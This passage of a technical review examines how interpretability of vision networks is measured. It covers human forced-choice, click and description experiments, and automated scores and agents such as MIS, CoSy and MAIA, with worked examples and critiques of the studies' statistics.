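These image experiments from 2017 to 2021 used convolutional networks, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to vision transformers and models that combine images with text. Some studies of newer models gave people tasks other than prediction. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at heat maps for images containing at least two objects and named the class each map was about. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the parts of paintings they considered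 relevant to a phrase such as "convex mirror", then ranked seven heat maps. A map could do well in both studies by outlining the right object, even if it didn't help people predict how the model would respond to another image.

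## Can people tell what a feature inside the network responds to?

Researchers often try to describe a network's units to learn what the network responds to, and not just where in the image it responds. They study the photographs or synthetic feature visualisations that activate a unit most.

If the nine photographs that most strongly activate a unit all show dogs with floppy ears, a viewer may conclude that the unit detects floppy ears when it actually responds to brown fur or to dog faces in general. A correct description should let the viewer predict which other images will activate the unit, and since 2020 several experiments have measured how well people can do this.

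### Photographs against synthetic images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could predict which photograph would strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1, a convolutional network. In the main task, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it very weakly. They also saw two new photographs, one with very high activation and one with very low. Participants chose the one they expected to activate the unit strongly, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The experimenters told them after each trial whether they were right.

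In a first experiment, ten participants were right in 92% of trials with photographs as references and in 82% with synthetic images. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. When they saw only the two test photographs, without references, they were close to chance. The experimenters had included reference photographs only as a simple baseline and did not expect them to do better than synthetic images. Supporters of synthetic images believed they isolate the pattern a unit responds to, whereas a photograph also contains many irrelevant things.

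In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. Experts on convolutional networks did no better than lay participants. Borowski and colleagues also varied the number and type of reference images. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images.

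Two remarks in the paper became important later. Three participants said the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions. The experimenters also admit they were often surprised when participants found the correct image, and that they did not know how people had done it.

The test images were photographs, so photographs might seem to have an unfair advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images. This is a good answer if the goal is to predict activations, but it leaves open whether either kind of reference shows what causes them.

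### Predicting the effect of a hidden patch

Dog eyes almost always appear with dog faces, so ordinary photographs can't easily show which of the two a unit responds to. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether synthetic images help people tell such causes apart.

The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each partly hidden by a 90 × 90 pixel square of uniform colour. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants chose the copy they expected to activate the unit more. For example, someone who knows that the unit responds to dog eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

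The study comprised more than 12,000 trials with 323 crowdsourced participants, plus tests of two experts. The main results come from five groups of 50. One group saw synthetic references, one saw photographs, one saw a mixture of both, and one saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. These four groups all scored between 66% and 68% on average. The fifth group saw no references and still scored 60%.

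Synthetic images therefore had no clear advantage over photographs, and references of any kind added only six to eight points. People without references could do better than chance because units often respond to the main object. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object gave about 63% correct answers, without any knowledge of the unit. A rule based on contrast, which assumes that hiding a uniform area such as a blue sky has little effect, did equally well.

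The two experts, who had designed the experiment, scored only one to six points higher than the participants, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. The task itself may partly explain them, because a square of fixed size can cover only half of the important pattern or much more than the pattern. People did better when the two squares had very different effects on the unit.

### More readable synthetic images

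Synthetic images might also have helped so little because they were hard to interpret. The 2020 and 2021 experiments used a popular 2017 method that produces mostly fine-grained noise on larger, newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a replacement called MACO.

MACO treats an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore keeps the magnitudes r fixed at their average over natural photographs and adjusts only the phases φ until the image activates the unit as strongly as possible:

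x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. During the search, MACO also crops the image at random and adds noise, so that the result doesn't depend on the exact value of a few pixels.

Fel and colleagues repeated the hidden-patch task with 174 participants and three networks. People who saw MACO images did significantly better than people who saw images from the 2017 method, whose results did not differ significantly from those of people who saw no visualisation. Units from the vision transformer were harder to predict than units from the two convolutional networks.

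This is good evidence that MACO improves on the older images, but the study had no group with photographs, so it can't show whether MACO images now work as well as photographs. All the units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a class such as "white shark". A participant who recognises a shark in the visualisation can guess that hiding the shark matters, but a unit in the middle of the network may not have such an obvious name.

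Images that looked more natural also activated the network less. In one test, MACO images gave class units an average score of about 5. When the experimenters removed the random crops, the noise and a mask that fades out unimportant areas, the score rose to almost 12, but the images looked less natural. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may need to look unnatural to reveal certain things about a network, such as a shortcut. Human viewers also can't tell whether the network processes a synthetic image in the same way as a photograph.

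### Nine networks and harder pairs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, again used the choice between two photographs, this time to compare nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The experimenters tested 84 randomly chosen units from each network and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed all their quality checks.

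With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more images. People did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

The trials behind the 80% score used the most and least activating photographs in the whole dataset, so the score may overstate how well people understand most units. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with the same references but less extreme test photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and fell further at the lower ones. With synthetic references, it was already close to chance at the 99th percentile.

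An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do, so it is still a strong example by ordinary standards. A description that fails on such images covers only a tiny part of what the unit does. The drop in participants' performance might reflect an unfair test if the most extreme images formed a separate group with its own pattern. Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign of separate groups, because the number of images fell smoothly towards the highest activations. This makes a separate group less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a unit that responds to several patterns can also have a smooth distribution.

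The experiments are also expensive. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. This is one reason researchers have developed automated versions, such as the one in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023).

### Single units or combinations of units?

The comparison of nine networks assumed that each feature belongs to a single unit. If the superposition hypothesis is right, this is often false, and a unit that people can't describe may be the wrong thing to test. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared single units with combinations of units.

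They found the combinations with a technique called non-negative matrix factorisation. It starts from a table A that lists the activation of every unit for every image, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ Z · Dᵀ

Each column of D is a dictionary element, a list of weights for how much each unit contributes to one pattern. For example, a unit that responds to both cars and cat faces could contribute to one element with units for wheels and to another with units for fur. Z records how strongly each pattern occurs in each image. No entry in D or Z may be negative.

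In three experiments, 481 participants gave 16,835 responses, choosing between two test images as in the earlier studies. One group saw references for single units and another saw references for dictionary elements. Participants did better with dictionary elements in both networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

The choice also affected the comparison between the networks. ResNet-50 was clearly easier to understand than VGG16 only when the experimenters tested dictionary elements. To explain this, Colin and colleagues measured how far each element is concentrated on a single unit:

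H = (√p − Σd / √Σd²) / (√p − 1)

where d stands for the element's weights and p is the number of units. With four units, an element that uses only one of them scores 1, an element that uses two equally scores 0.59, and an element that uses all four equally scores 0. The elements of ResNet-50 had lower scores than those of VGG16. Its patterns are spread over more units, so testing units one at a time makes it look less understandable than it is.

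These results support the use of dictionaries, but only for helping people see what a set of images has in common, which they can do without knowing what causes the activation. Participants also still had to choose between two images, and this format turned out to be flawed.

### Right answers by elimination

A participant can choose the right image without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, the weakly activating references in a trial might all show corn, while the strongly activating ones show a confusing mixture of things. If one of the two test images also shows corn, the participant can see that the unit doesn't respond to corn and choose the other image.

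Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters in two of the nine networks from 2023, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32. For each unit, they ranked 50,000 images by activation and replaced the strongly activating references with images ranked around 25,000th. They kept the weakly activating references and the question the same. Images from the middle of the ranking contain almost no information about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored 50% if the task measured only how well people understand a unit.

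| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Trials | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Correct with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1–62.0% | 51.3–55.9% |
| Published score with normal references | 83% | 80% |
| Difference | 23 points | about 26 points |

Participants scored above chance on both networks, most likely by elimination, because the weakly activating images were the only informative references left. The test photographs alone were probably not enough to identify the answer, since Borowski's participants scored close to chance without references, although that was on a different network.

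ResNet-50 has a higher published score than ViT-B/32, but the order reverses when Colin and colleagues subtract each network's own baseline. That reversal depends on using subtraction. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points above its baseline (57.5%), and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of a possible 46.4 (56.9%), so the two are practically tied when each gain is measured as a share of the possible gain. The control therefore doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand, but it does show that a three-point gap can't rank networks when their baselines differ by more than six points.

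This criticism applies less to the advantage of photographs over synthetic images. In the 2020 study, participants also did better with photographs when they saw no weakly activating references, so elimination can't fully explain the advantage. But the gap was about 8 points with a single strongly activating reference, compared with 19 points with the full set. Photographs of what a unit ignores may be easier to use for elimination than synthetic images.

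### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without answer options, so participants cannot succeed by eliminating the wrong one. Participants first see three kinds of hints about a feature: a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heat map for each photograph showing which parts activate it. The heat maps come from RISE, which here scores pixels by their effect on the feature instead of on a class score. In the click task, participants see a new photograph and click where they think the feature is present. In the description task, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

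The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of each network. To make the networks comparable, the experimenters took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories in ImageNet and used the three features that mattered most to each network's classification of it. This gave each network 1,677 trials and between 545 and 1,305 different features.

The click score compares the click with a RISE map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked pixel, and let m be the same share for the map's average value. The score is

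s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise.

Suppose the average value is higher than the values of 70% of the pixels, so m = 0.7. A click on a pixel with a higher value than 91% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.21/0.3 = 0.85. A click on a pixel with a higher value than only 35% scores 0.25. A click exactly at the average scores 0.5, which the paper treats as chance. But random clicks would average 0.5 only if m were 0.5, and in this example they would average 0.40. The score is therefore less uniform across features than the paper suggests.

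Descriptions get two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and crops of the nine photographs, each taken where the RISE map peaks. Descriptions of unrelated features score about 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, as measured by a language model.

### Supervised networks and foundation models

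Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from photographs with class labels (supervised training). The other four are foundation models, which researchers train on very large collections of images and reuse for many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

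The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The table gives each network's median scores, with click scores out of 100.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
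| Confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

Every foundation model scored below ViT-B on clicks, plausibility and agreement. People felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement, so confidence is a poor guide to whether people have understood a feature.

The best predictor of a network's scores was locality, meaning how strongly its features concentrate on small areas of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it by applying the formula for H to the pixels of the RISE maps, so that a map with a single bright pixel scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0. Across the six networks, locality correlated with click scores at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82. A small marked area shows people more precisely what to look at than one that covers half the scene. DINOv3, whose training encourages local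 features, scored almost nine points higher on clicks than DINOv2.

Scores were also higher for networks that matched people's judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Accuracy on ImageNet and on two other tasks did not significantly predict any of the scores.

### Six networks are very few

The difference between ViT-B and the foundation models is based on thousands of responses but only one supervised network of that size. On clicks, the smaller ViT-S scored less than one point above DINOv3 and CLIP. The choice of photographs may also favour the supervised networks, which learned to name classes of objects. The experimenters trained the autoencoders and selected the features using ImageNet photographs, which are sorted by class. Street scenes or medical images might produce a different ranking.

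The correlations are even weaker evidence. With six networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation between plausibility and segmentation performance was −0.77, which is strongly negative but not significant. The data are consistent with either no relationship or a strong negative one, so the paper's conclusion that understandability and performance are independent is too strong.

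The paper also calls these figures Spearman correlations, which use only the order of the networks, but some of them don't appear to be. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference abstract on the click task by Colin, Oliver and Serre, lists the scores behind some of the figures. The published values of −0.48 for ImageNet accuracy and 0.84 for broad similarity match ordinary (Pearson) correlations of these scores. Correlating the ranks instead gives about −0.75 and 0.77, and the second value is no longer significant. Even these results depend on a small difference between two networks. DINOv3 and CLIP are 0.1 points apart on clicks, and swapping their order would change the correlations to about −0.55 and 0.60.

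Colin and colleagues list the paper as under review, so some of this may still change.

### The features depend on the autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder reproduces a network's activations only approximately. The experimenters measured how closely it did so by R², which is 1 for a perfect copy. R² was about 0.71 for both supervised networks, 0.73 for CLIP, 0.80 for DINOv2, 0.82 for DINOv3 and 0.90 for SigLIP. The autoencoder therefore left out the most in the supervised networks, and the missing part could be the hardest to understand.

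Colin and colleagues argue that reproduction quality can't explain the results, because ViT-S and ViT-B have almost the same R² but their click scores differ by nearly six points. This shows that something else matters too, but R² may still be relevant, since its correlation with the click scores across all six networks is about −0.76.

They also trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random starting point and checked which features reappeared. Between about 50% (CLIP and DINOv3) and 84% (DINOv2) of features did. Using only those features changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised networks still scored higher than all four foundation models. The order of the two groups is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in one training run.

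### RISE maps appear at every stage

RISE maps serve as the hints participants see, determine whether their clicks count as correct, and are used to measure locality. They also determine which parts of the photographs the plausibility score uses. An error in RISE could therefore affect the explanation, the score and the supposed cause of the score at the same time.

For example, if a feature responds weakly to many parts of an image, its RISE map may be mostly noise, because RISE estimates importance from a limited number of random masks. The noise would make the map look diffuse, which lowers the measured locality. It would also mislead participants and give them an unpredictable target, which lowers the click score. Locality and click scores would then be positively correlated even if people understood local and diffuse features equally well.

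Colin and colleagues checked the click scores by scoring the original clicks against heat maps from HSIC, another method that computes heat maps by changing parts of the image. ViT-B still came first with 73.8, followed by DINOv3 with 72.4 and CLIP with 72.2. Its lead over these two shrank from more than 6 points to less than 2, and ViT-S fell below both with 69.2. DINOv2 scored 64.9 and SigLIP 57.8. The rank correlation between the original and HSIC-based scores was 0.71, which isn't significant with six networks.

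The paper concludes that the broad order of the models doesn't depend on RISE. That is true for the low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP, but much less clear for the claim that foundation models are generally harder to understand, because the difference between ViT-B and the two best foundation models almost disappears. The check also covers only the target of the clicks. Participants still saw RISE maps as hints, and the locality measure still came from RISE.

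The description task offers some support, because its scores changed little when the experimenters replaced the cut-outs around the RISE peaks with whole photographs. Among the five larger networks, ViT-B also ranked first and SigLIP last with all seven scoring models. But these models compare a description with photographs and have no access to the feature itself. If a feature responds to the texture of grass and the photographs that activate it most all show sheep on grass, the description "sheep" can score well and still be wrong. Hiding the sheep and measuring the feature's activation would reveal the mistake.

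The locality result also differs from earlier evidence. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how localised a unit's activation is and how well people understood the unit in the 2023 experiment. They studied single units with the older task, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Comparing local and diffuse features within each network would be a stronger test than comparing six averages, since even the network with the fewest features supplied 545.

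## Can a computer model replace the human judge?

The 2023 study that used human participants to compare nine networks cost at least $12,000 and covered only 767 units. A large network has tens of thousands of units, and a sparse autoencoder can add thousands of features. Researchers have therefore tried to automate two of the participants' tasks: judging whether a unit responds to something recognisable, and checking whether a verbal label describes the unit correctly.

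### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau and colleagues published an early automatic method, Network Dissection, in 2017. It uses photographs in which people have outlined and labelled concepts such as "dog" or "grass". For each unit, it takes the strongest 0.5% of activations, marks where in the photographs they occur, and compares the marked areas with the outlines of every concept. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, give the measure of fit as intersection over union:

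overlap = area covered by both / area covered by either

Suppose the marked areas cover 400 pixels, the dog outlines cover 500, and they share 300. Together they cover 600 pixels, so the overlap is 300/600 = 0.5. The unit gets the label of the concept with the greatest overlap.

The method can only find concepts that someone has already labelled. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, object that it needs many annotations and measures only how well units fit the concepts researchers expected. If a unit responds to a hospital tag but nobody has outlined tags, the unit will look meaningless or get the wrong label, even though a hospital would want to find such a unit.

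### A similarity model takes the forced-choice test

A more flexible approach has a model, instead of a person, choose between two photographs using strongly and weakly activating reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues released the responses from their 2023 study, with confidence ratings and reaction times, so that others could develop automatic substitutes for human judges.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues built a simulated observer for *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. It uses LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing their activations in a convolutional network. The simulated observer compares each test photograph with the nine strongly activating references, keeps the similarity to the closest one, and chooses the test photograph with the higher similarity.

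They then checked whether the simulated observer chose the same photographs as people for units in ResNet-50. Agreement reached 0.71 at best, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the match was good only in the early layers. LPIPS may depend too much on visual detail for later layers, where two photographs that look quite different can activate a unit because both show dogs.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced LPIPS with DreamSim, a similarity model tuned on human judgements of which images are alike. They also used the weakly activating references. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating references and E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test photograph q and the images in E. The observer computes

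Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

for both test photographs, q⁺ and q⁻. Its probability of choosing the right one is

p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5, and α sets how confident the observer is. The average of p over 20 pairs of test photographs is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

The published value of α is 0.16, which can't be right for the formula as printed. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the bracket can't exceed 4 and p can't exceed about 0.65, yet the paper reports average scores of 0.99 for some groups of units. Dividing the bracket by 0.16 gives more plausible results. For example, if q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.55 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.40, the bracket is 0.25 − (−0.05) = 0.30, and p is σ(0.30/0.16), or about 0.87.

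### How closely the score matches people

For the units in the 2023 data, the machine score and the human score correlate at 0.80. Each human score is based on only about 30 responses, and this sampling noise alone would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.82, so these data could hardly distinguish a better model from this one.

The correlation rises to 0.98 for averages over whole networks. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the 14 experimental conditions cover only nine networks. Two of the networks appear several times, probably because they were also tested with harder photographs. Part of the correlation probably comes from both the observer and the participants doing worse on those photographs.

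Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also made predictions before collecting new human data, which is a much stricter check. From units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had tested, they picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each network. The high group averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low group averaged 0.63 and 0.59. They then ran the usual experiment with 236 participants. People did best on high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen ones and worst on low-scoring ones. Across the new units, the correlation between score and human performance was 0.85.

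### What scoring every unit revealed

The automatic score made it possible to test more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that the same work with human participants would cost over a billion dollars.

Average scores for the networks ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to score lower (correlation roughly −0.55). This goes beyond the 2023 finding that larger networks are no easier to understand. Much of the difference between networks came from their lowest-scoring units. Some networks had a separate group of units that scored just above 0.5, which the observer could hardly predict.

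Scores generally rose towards the later layers and fell just before the output. They were also higher in wider layers, which fits the superposition hypothesis, since fewer features need to share each unit when a layer has more units. This evidence is only suggestive because width varies with other properties, such as depth.

The researchers also followed a ResNet-50 through training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined while accuracy kept rising. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours or basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complicated ones.

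The score was above chance even before training, apparently because many units with random weights respond to colour. If a unit's strongly activating images are all blue, the observer can easily pick the blue test photograph. This prediction may be correct, but a high score does not show that the unit has learned anything. A score of 0.5 is therefore the wrong baseline for judging what training has added.

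The formula uses the weakly activating references, so the simulated observer can also choose correctly by elimination, as participants did. Repeating the control with uninformative references would measure how much elimination adds to its score, and would be far cheaper with the simulated observer than with people.

### The Monosemanticity Score

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoid the choice between two photographs. They ask how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. Their Monosemanticity Score uses a large set of images and gives more weight to those that activate the feature strongly. It is in essence

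MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

summed over all pairs of different images n and m. Here aₙ is the feature's activation for image n, rescaled so that the lowest activation is 0 and the highest is 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of the two images according to DINOv2.

For example, suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 for two photographs of parrots and 0.1 for a photograph of a phone. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the phone. The weights of the three pairs are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is 0.738/0.98, or about 0.75. (The paper prints the number of pairs as the denominator. With that denominator a feature that is inactive for most images would score close to zero, which contradicts the published scores of up to 1.00.)

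To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues asked 71 people a total of 1,000 questions. For each question, people saw two sets of images, each strongly activating a different feature, and chose the set that was more focused on a single thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was only 55.7% when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1, but it rose to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score can therefore separate a clear feature from a very mixed one, but it is little better than chance at ranking two features with similar scores.

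Sparse autoencoder features do much better than the original units on the same score. In the layers of a CLIP vision transformer, the best original unit scored 0.01, while the best features of one type of autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 0.73, even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had units. With 64 times as many features, the best one scored 1.00 in every layer. A larger set of features has more chances to contain an extreme score, so reporting only the best feature favours larger autoencoders, but this can't explain the gap at equal size.

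The way the score treats weak activations may explain part of it. A sparse feature has an activation of exactly zero on most images, so they drop out of the sum. An original unit often gives ordinary images a value near the middle of its range, perhaps 0.5, so each pair of them gets a weight of 0.25. There are so many of these pairs that they can outweigh the few images the unit responds to most, even if those all show parrots. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference between original units and autoencoder features in an exploratory test with their own score, which uses only extreme images. The two studies used different networks and autoencoders, so the disagreement has several possible causes, but it shows that the choice of automatic judge can matter as much as the choice of features.

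### Turning a label into pictures

CoSy, short for "concept synthesis", tests whether a description of a unit is correct, which neither of these scores does. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the description, the experimenter runs them through the network, and a formula compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs.

Suppose someone has labelled a unit "floppy ears". In this invented example, its activations are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 for five control photographs and 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.7 for four generated pictures of floppy ears. CoSy's main measure, AUC, is the share of all possible pairs in which the generated picture has the higher activation. The first generated picture beats three of the control photographs and the other three beat all five, so

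AUC = (3 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 20 = 0.90

Random labels should score about 0.5. The other measure is the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations:

MAD = (1.3 − 0.6) / 0.34 ≈ 2.1

If the label had been "beach" and the generated pictures had produced 0.3, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.95, AUC would be 10/20 = 0.5 and MAD would be about −0.1.

Kopf and colleagues tested CoSy with a positive and a null control. They chose output units, whose correct labels are their class names, and compared these labels with random ones on four networks. The correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and the random ones 0.44 to 0.49. CoSy therefore distinguishes right labels from wrong ones when the label names an ordinary object.

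They then tested three labelling methods on 50 units per network from layers just before the output, where nobody knows the correct labels. MILAN writes free-form descriptions of the images that most activate a unit. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to choose from a long list of words, and INVERT chooses from the dataset's labels. The table gives the average AUC for the networks trained on ImageNet.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
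|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

INVERT has a built-in advantage because it selects the label with the highest AUC on real photographs. MILAN may have a disadvantage because it tends to produce vague labels such as "white areas", which an image generator can't draw reliably. Kopf and colleagues reply that an explanation should be understandable. That is fair for a label like "nothing", but "white areas" could correctly describe a unit in an early layer, and in that case the low score would be due to the generator's limitations.

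A label can also score well for the wrong reason. If the unit responds to brown fur and the generator draws floppy ears mostly on brown dogs, "floppy ears" will get a high AUC. Labels that are too narrow can also score well. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures of poodles will activate it more strongly than nearly every control photograph, so "poodle" will look like an excellent label.

### Predicting activations from a label

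Simulation penalises narrow labels because it tests them on a wide range of images. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, adapted the idea from work on language models. They give SigLIP a label and a new image, and it estimates the probability that the image contains the labelled concept. They use this probability as the simulated activation and correlate it with the real activation across many images. For a unit that responds to all dogs, the label "poodle" would wrongly produce low simulated activations for huskies and spaniels, which would lower the correlation.

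They also score a label by replacing the unit's real activations with the simulated ones and measuring how the network's output changes. This tests whether the label captures the part of the unit's activity that the rest of the network uses.

The method can test descriptions with several weighted parts, such as "2 × dog + 1 × pet". One ResNet-50 unit responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so a single label would miss one of the two. The weighted descriptions scored more than three times as high on the insertion measure as those from existing methods, including Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect. Part of this advantage is expected, because Oikarinen and Weng fit the weights to predict activations over the whole range, while the older methods concentrate on the strongest activations.

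Oikarinen and Weng insist that one model should find the descriptions and a different one should test them. If one model did both, the same error about a word's meaning could affect both steps and give a wrong description a high score. They follow this rule only partly, because one version of their method uses two SigLIP models of different sizes for the two steps, and models from the same family may well share such errors.

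### An agent that runs its own experiments

All these methods apply a fixed procedure to every unit. A human researcher would look at the first results, form a hypothesis and design the next test accordingly. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, a system designed to automate this process. It is built on GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images.

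MAIA writes short programs that call tools to retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs that most activate a unit, generate pictures from text, edit existing ones and measure the unit's activation for each. For instance, after finding that a unit responds to bow ties, it can generate a bow tie on a pet and another on a child to see whether the wearer matters. It can also add antelope horns to a horse, a combination that ordinary datasets are unlikely to contain.

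Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks and compared it with MILAN. For a quarter of the units, human experts also wrote descriptions, using the same tools as MAIA. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the unit and seven for pictures that should not. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked, from all the unit's 42 prompts, the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst. If a description is good, pictures made from its best-fitting prompts should activate the unit strongly, and those made from its worst-fitting prompts should barely activate it.

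MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's on all three networks and often about as well as the experts'. MILAN is a weak baseline, with near-random results on CoSy, so the comparison with the experts is more informative. Every stage, from writing MAIA's descriptions to producing and matching the prompts, also used a GPT-4 model, which may interpret MAIA's wording more reliably than a person's.

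Synthetic units have a known correct description, so they can be used to check MAIA's conclusions. To build one, Rott Shaham and colleagues take a description from a collection of 60,000 that people wrote for real units. They pass it to an object detector, Grounded DINO, and to SAM, a program that outlines what the detector finds. The synthetic unit returns the probability that the described thing is in the image, along with an image showing where it is. MAIA can experiment on it exactly as on a real unit, and the experimenters can compare its conclusion with the original description. Here too MAIA beat MILAN and came close to the human experts.

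Synthetic units are a useful positive control, but they are easier to explain than the units of a real network. The experimenters build each synthetic unit from a short description in words, and a real unit may not have one. The detector also makes mistakes, so even a synthetic unit's behaviour doesn't match its description perfectly.

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from too few images. To reduce the bias, they let MAIA send results to a new instance of GPT-4V, which describes them without access to the earlier experiments.

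MAIA is also expensive to run at scale. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), running it with a newer and cheaper language model cost about $65 for 100 units of a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 units of a vision transformer. The first attempt produced no description for roughly 10 of the ResNet units and 20 of the transformer units. At those prices, a dictionary of 10,000 features would cost between $6,500 and $11,600. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for a dictionary of thousands of features, but affordable for the handful that a cheaper method has selected as important.

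### Autoencoder features against human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, return to labelled data but add an intervention. They start by recording, for every image, whether each autoencoder feature is active and whether people have annotated each attribute, such as a striped belly on a bird. They measure the match with the F₁ score:

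F₁ = 2 × images with both / (images with the feature active + images with the attribute)

If a feature is active in 80 images, 100 images show a striped belly, and 60 have both, the score is 120/180, or 0.67.

An autoencoder may split one attribute among several features, for example one for striped bellies on small birds and another for those on large birds. The method therefore builds a group of features. It picks the feature that fits best, sets aside the images this feature covers, and looks for another feature to cover the rest, repeating this until the F₁ score stops improving. The group counts as active when at least one member is active. This works for small and large birds, but not if one feature represents stripes and another represents bellies, because the group would then also be active for a striped wing.

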